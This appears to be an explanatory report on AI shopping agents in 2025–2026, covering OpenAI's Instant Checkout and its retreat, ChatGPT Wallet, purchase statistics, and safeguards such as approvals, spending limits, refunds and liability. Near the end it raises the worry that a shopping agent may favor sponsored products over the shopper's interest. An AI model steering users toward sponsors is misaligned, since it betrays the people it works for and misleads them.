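OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on September 29, 2025. Americans could use it to buy from American sellers on Etsy, a marketplace known for handmade and vintage goods, and OpenAI said that more than a million merchants using Shopify's software would follow. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) describes the steps:

1. The shopper asks a question, such as what to buy a ceramics lover, and ChatGPT shows some products.
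2. If a product supports Instant Checkout, the shopper can tap "Buy" and confirm the order, shipping and payment details without leaving the chat.
3. ChatGPT passes the details to the seller, who accepts or declines the order.
4. The seller takes the payment through its usual provider, ships the product and handles any return.

The payment used an encrypted token in place of the card, and the token worked only for a specific amount and seller. Shoppers could buy one item at a time. Sellers paid OpenAI a small fee, which OpenAI said had no effect on prices or on which products ChatGPT showed.

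With Instant Checkout, shoppers chose the product, saw the price and confirmed the payment themselves, so the discomfort Forrester measured with agents paying on their own can't explain why people didn't use it. They might still have been reluctant to give ChatGPT a card number, as some people were in the hotel study.

### Why few people bought inside ChatGPT

OpenAI pulled back in March 2026, saying it would let merchants use their own checkouts and concentrate on helping people find products. The Information, citing one person familiar with the project, reported that staff had realized users were researching products in ChatGPT but not buying through it. It also reported that only a few merchants had been selling this way, and said OpenAI's reasons for the change were unclear.

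According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there*, Shopify's president said that only about a dozen of the company's millions of merchants were selling through AI tools, and that the AI companies were causing the delay. OpenAI had to add each merchant individually. As of February, it had no system for collecting and paying state sales taxes, which would have made a rapid expansion difficult.

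Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* lists other reported problems, including keeping product data accurate, supporting orders of several items, and connecting shops' loyalty schemes. OpenAI itself said the first version wasn't flexible enough.

These problems would have put off even shoppers who trusted ChatGPT completely. A traveler who wanted a suitcase and a luggage lock would have had to place two orders, and might have paid for shipping twice and earned no loyalty points. Even small inconveniences like these were a good reason to switch, because the traveler could easily open another tab and buy from a shop that already had their card and address.

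A low number of purchases doesn't show which of these causes is responsible. Suppose 1,000 people research a product they intend to buy. ChatGPT makes ten sales if 20 of them see a "Buy" button and half use it, or if 400 see the button and 2.5% use it. In the first case, OpenAI needs more merchants. In the second, it has the merchants, but something about buying in ChatGPT puts people off, such as distrust or the single-item limit.

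To tell the cases apart, we would need to know how often people who saw the button used it, and where the others bought the product. Without those numbers, the lack of merchants seems the safest explanation, since it would have kept sales low whatever people thought of ChatGPT. The main complication is that Etsy's sellers were available from the first day, so there was something to buy, though someone looking for an ordinary cabin suitcase might not have found one there.

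OpenAI's next step doesn't settle the question either. It moved purchases to the apps of companies such as Instacart and Target, where people can use existing accounts, and Shopify merchants got a checkout in a browser inside ChatGPT. This helps with product data, baskets and loyalty points. It would also reassure a shopper who trusts Target but not OpenAI with their card details, much as Expedia's familiar site may have reassured people in the hotel study.

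### Accounts, visits and purchases in late 2026

People now have far more ways to delegate a purchase, but companies mostly publish numbers that don't measure how many people do so. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21, 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half. That figure is a rough upper limit on how many people there could have delegated a purchase to Muse by then. The real number could be a tiny fraction of it, because someone can open an account to organize their email and never shop with it.

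Even a count of accounts is hard to find for OpenAI's dots. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying users, but neither figure shows how many people have a dot. When OpenAI introduced its payment feature, Wallet, on November 13, only American Pro subscribers could use it.

A useful count of AI purchases would start with the people who gave an agent a shopping task, then show how many received a proposed purchase, how many approved it and how many kept the product. It would also record whether the user or the agent suggested the purchase. An agent that finds replacement shampoo and asks for approval does more than one that pays for a suitcase the user chose, though both would count as one purchase.

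Data from retailers suggest that buying through AI is growing but still rare. Wahba cites one analysis in which AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of visits to retailers' websites, and another in which visits from AI had grown 393% in a year from a small base. Target's chief executive said agents generated only a small amount of sales.

These figures probably miss some of AI's influence. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) describes a shopper who discovers an unfamiliar retailer through an agent's product comparison but buys elsewhere. The retailer may see the agent's visit but can't connect it to a sale. OpenAI's staff reportedly saw the same pattern of researching in one place and buying in another.

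Shops also report that customers who use their assistants spend more. Walmart said that users of its assistant, Sparky, spent 35% more per order than the average customer. Sparky didn't necessarily cause the difference, since people with large orders may be more likely to ask for help. These customers were also mostly getting advice and making the purchase themselves.

Caution about delegating seems reasonable given how the agents perform. In the Visa test mentioned earlier, 22 agents each made 15 attempts to buy a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Only 57% of the attempts ended with a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents didn't ask the necessary questions, such as whether the television had to work with a game console.

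Wallet could provide a better test of distrust than Instant Checkout did. OpenAI doesn't have to add merchants one by one, because Wallet gives the agent a substitute card number that businesses can accept with their existing systems. If people with Wallet still do their research with a dot and then pay by themselves, a lack of merchants will be a less likely explanation. It will remain a possible one, because some retailers ban agents from their sites (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Pro subscribers are also likely to be unusually keen on AI, so heavy use among them wouldn't prove that other people are ready to use it.

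### Limits, approval, refunds and liability

People ask for similar safeguards across surveys. PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying* lists the right to approve purchases, human support, data protection, and clear ways to cancel or reverse an order. Forrester's respondents also wanted spending limits and an account of what the agent did and why. According to Wilson, 57% of Americans who would let AI buy for them would want to see its reasoning every time. However, experiments on explanations suggest that this could reassure people without helping them catch mistakes.

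ChatGPT Wallet provides approval more fully than any other safeguard, since the user has to authorize every purchase with a security check. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) also says that agents can't see the user's real card details, which addresses part of the worry about data.

**Spending limits** are mostly still to come. Wahba describes Wallet as letting agents pay within limits the customer sets. But according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), a Reuters story, users approve every purchase for now, and OpenAI expects them to eventually delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods. Spending limits could then replace some approvals. An agent with a $200 limit could buy the wrong $140 suitcase without asking, so people who want both spending limits and approvals would need a way to keep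 both.

Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, has built two demonstrations with the payment companies Visa and Skyfire. *Enhancing Trust in Agentic Commerce* describes the first, in which a shopper asks the Consumer Reports assistant about stainless steel pans, gets a recommendation based on the nonprofit's tests, and taps "Buy It For Me". The agent then pays with a substitute for the shopper's Visa card, using a browser the shopper can't see. This is convenient, but the shopper doesn't see the checkout page, where they might have noticed an unexpected fee. Consumer Reports acknowledges that a real product would need new guardrails and ways for people to give consent and set permissions.

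In the second demonstration, another company's shopping agent pays Consumer Reports for its blender ratings and shows them to the shopper before they choose. This addresses a different worry, that the agent may not be working for the shopper. According to Chain Store Age's *Survey*, 76% of people believe AI shopping agents should work for them, but only 27% believe they do. Independent ratings would make it harder for an agent to favor a sponsored blender, if it shows the ratings for every blender it considers.

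**Refunds** still depend mainly on the shop. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that businesses keep control of returns and that users keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective items. Neither arrangement gives users a general right to reverse an agent's purchase.

**Liability** is the least settled issue. Forrester's respondents expected the AI company to be responsible when an agent makes a mistake with a purchase, but they weren't confident that anyone would protect them. YouGov found Americans divided over who should be responsible.

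Wallet keeps a record of what the user authorized, which could help either side in a dispute. If the traveler approves one suitcase and the agent orders two, the record supports the traveler. If the suitcase arrives cracked, the card's protection for defective items should apply. But if the agent forgot to include the wheels in the height, the record would show that the traveler approved the suitcase that arrived. The suitcase isn't defective and the shop did nothing wrong, so unless OpenAI agreed to pay for its agent's mistake, the traveler would have to rely on the shop's return policy.
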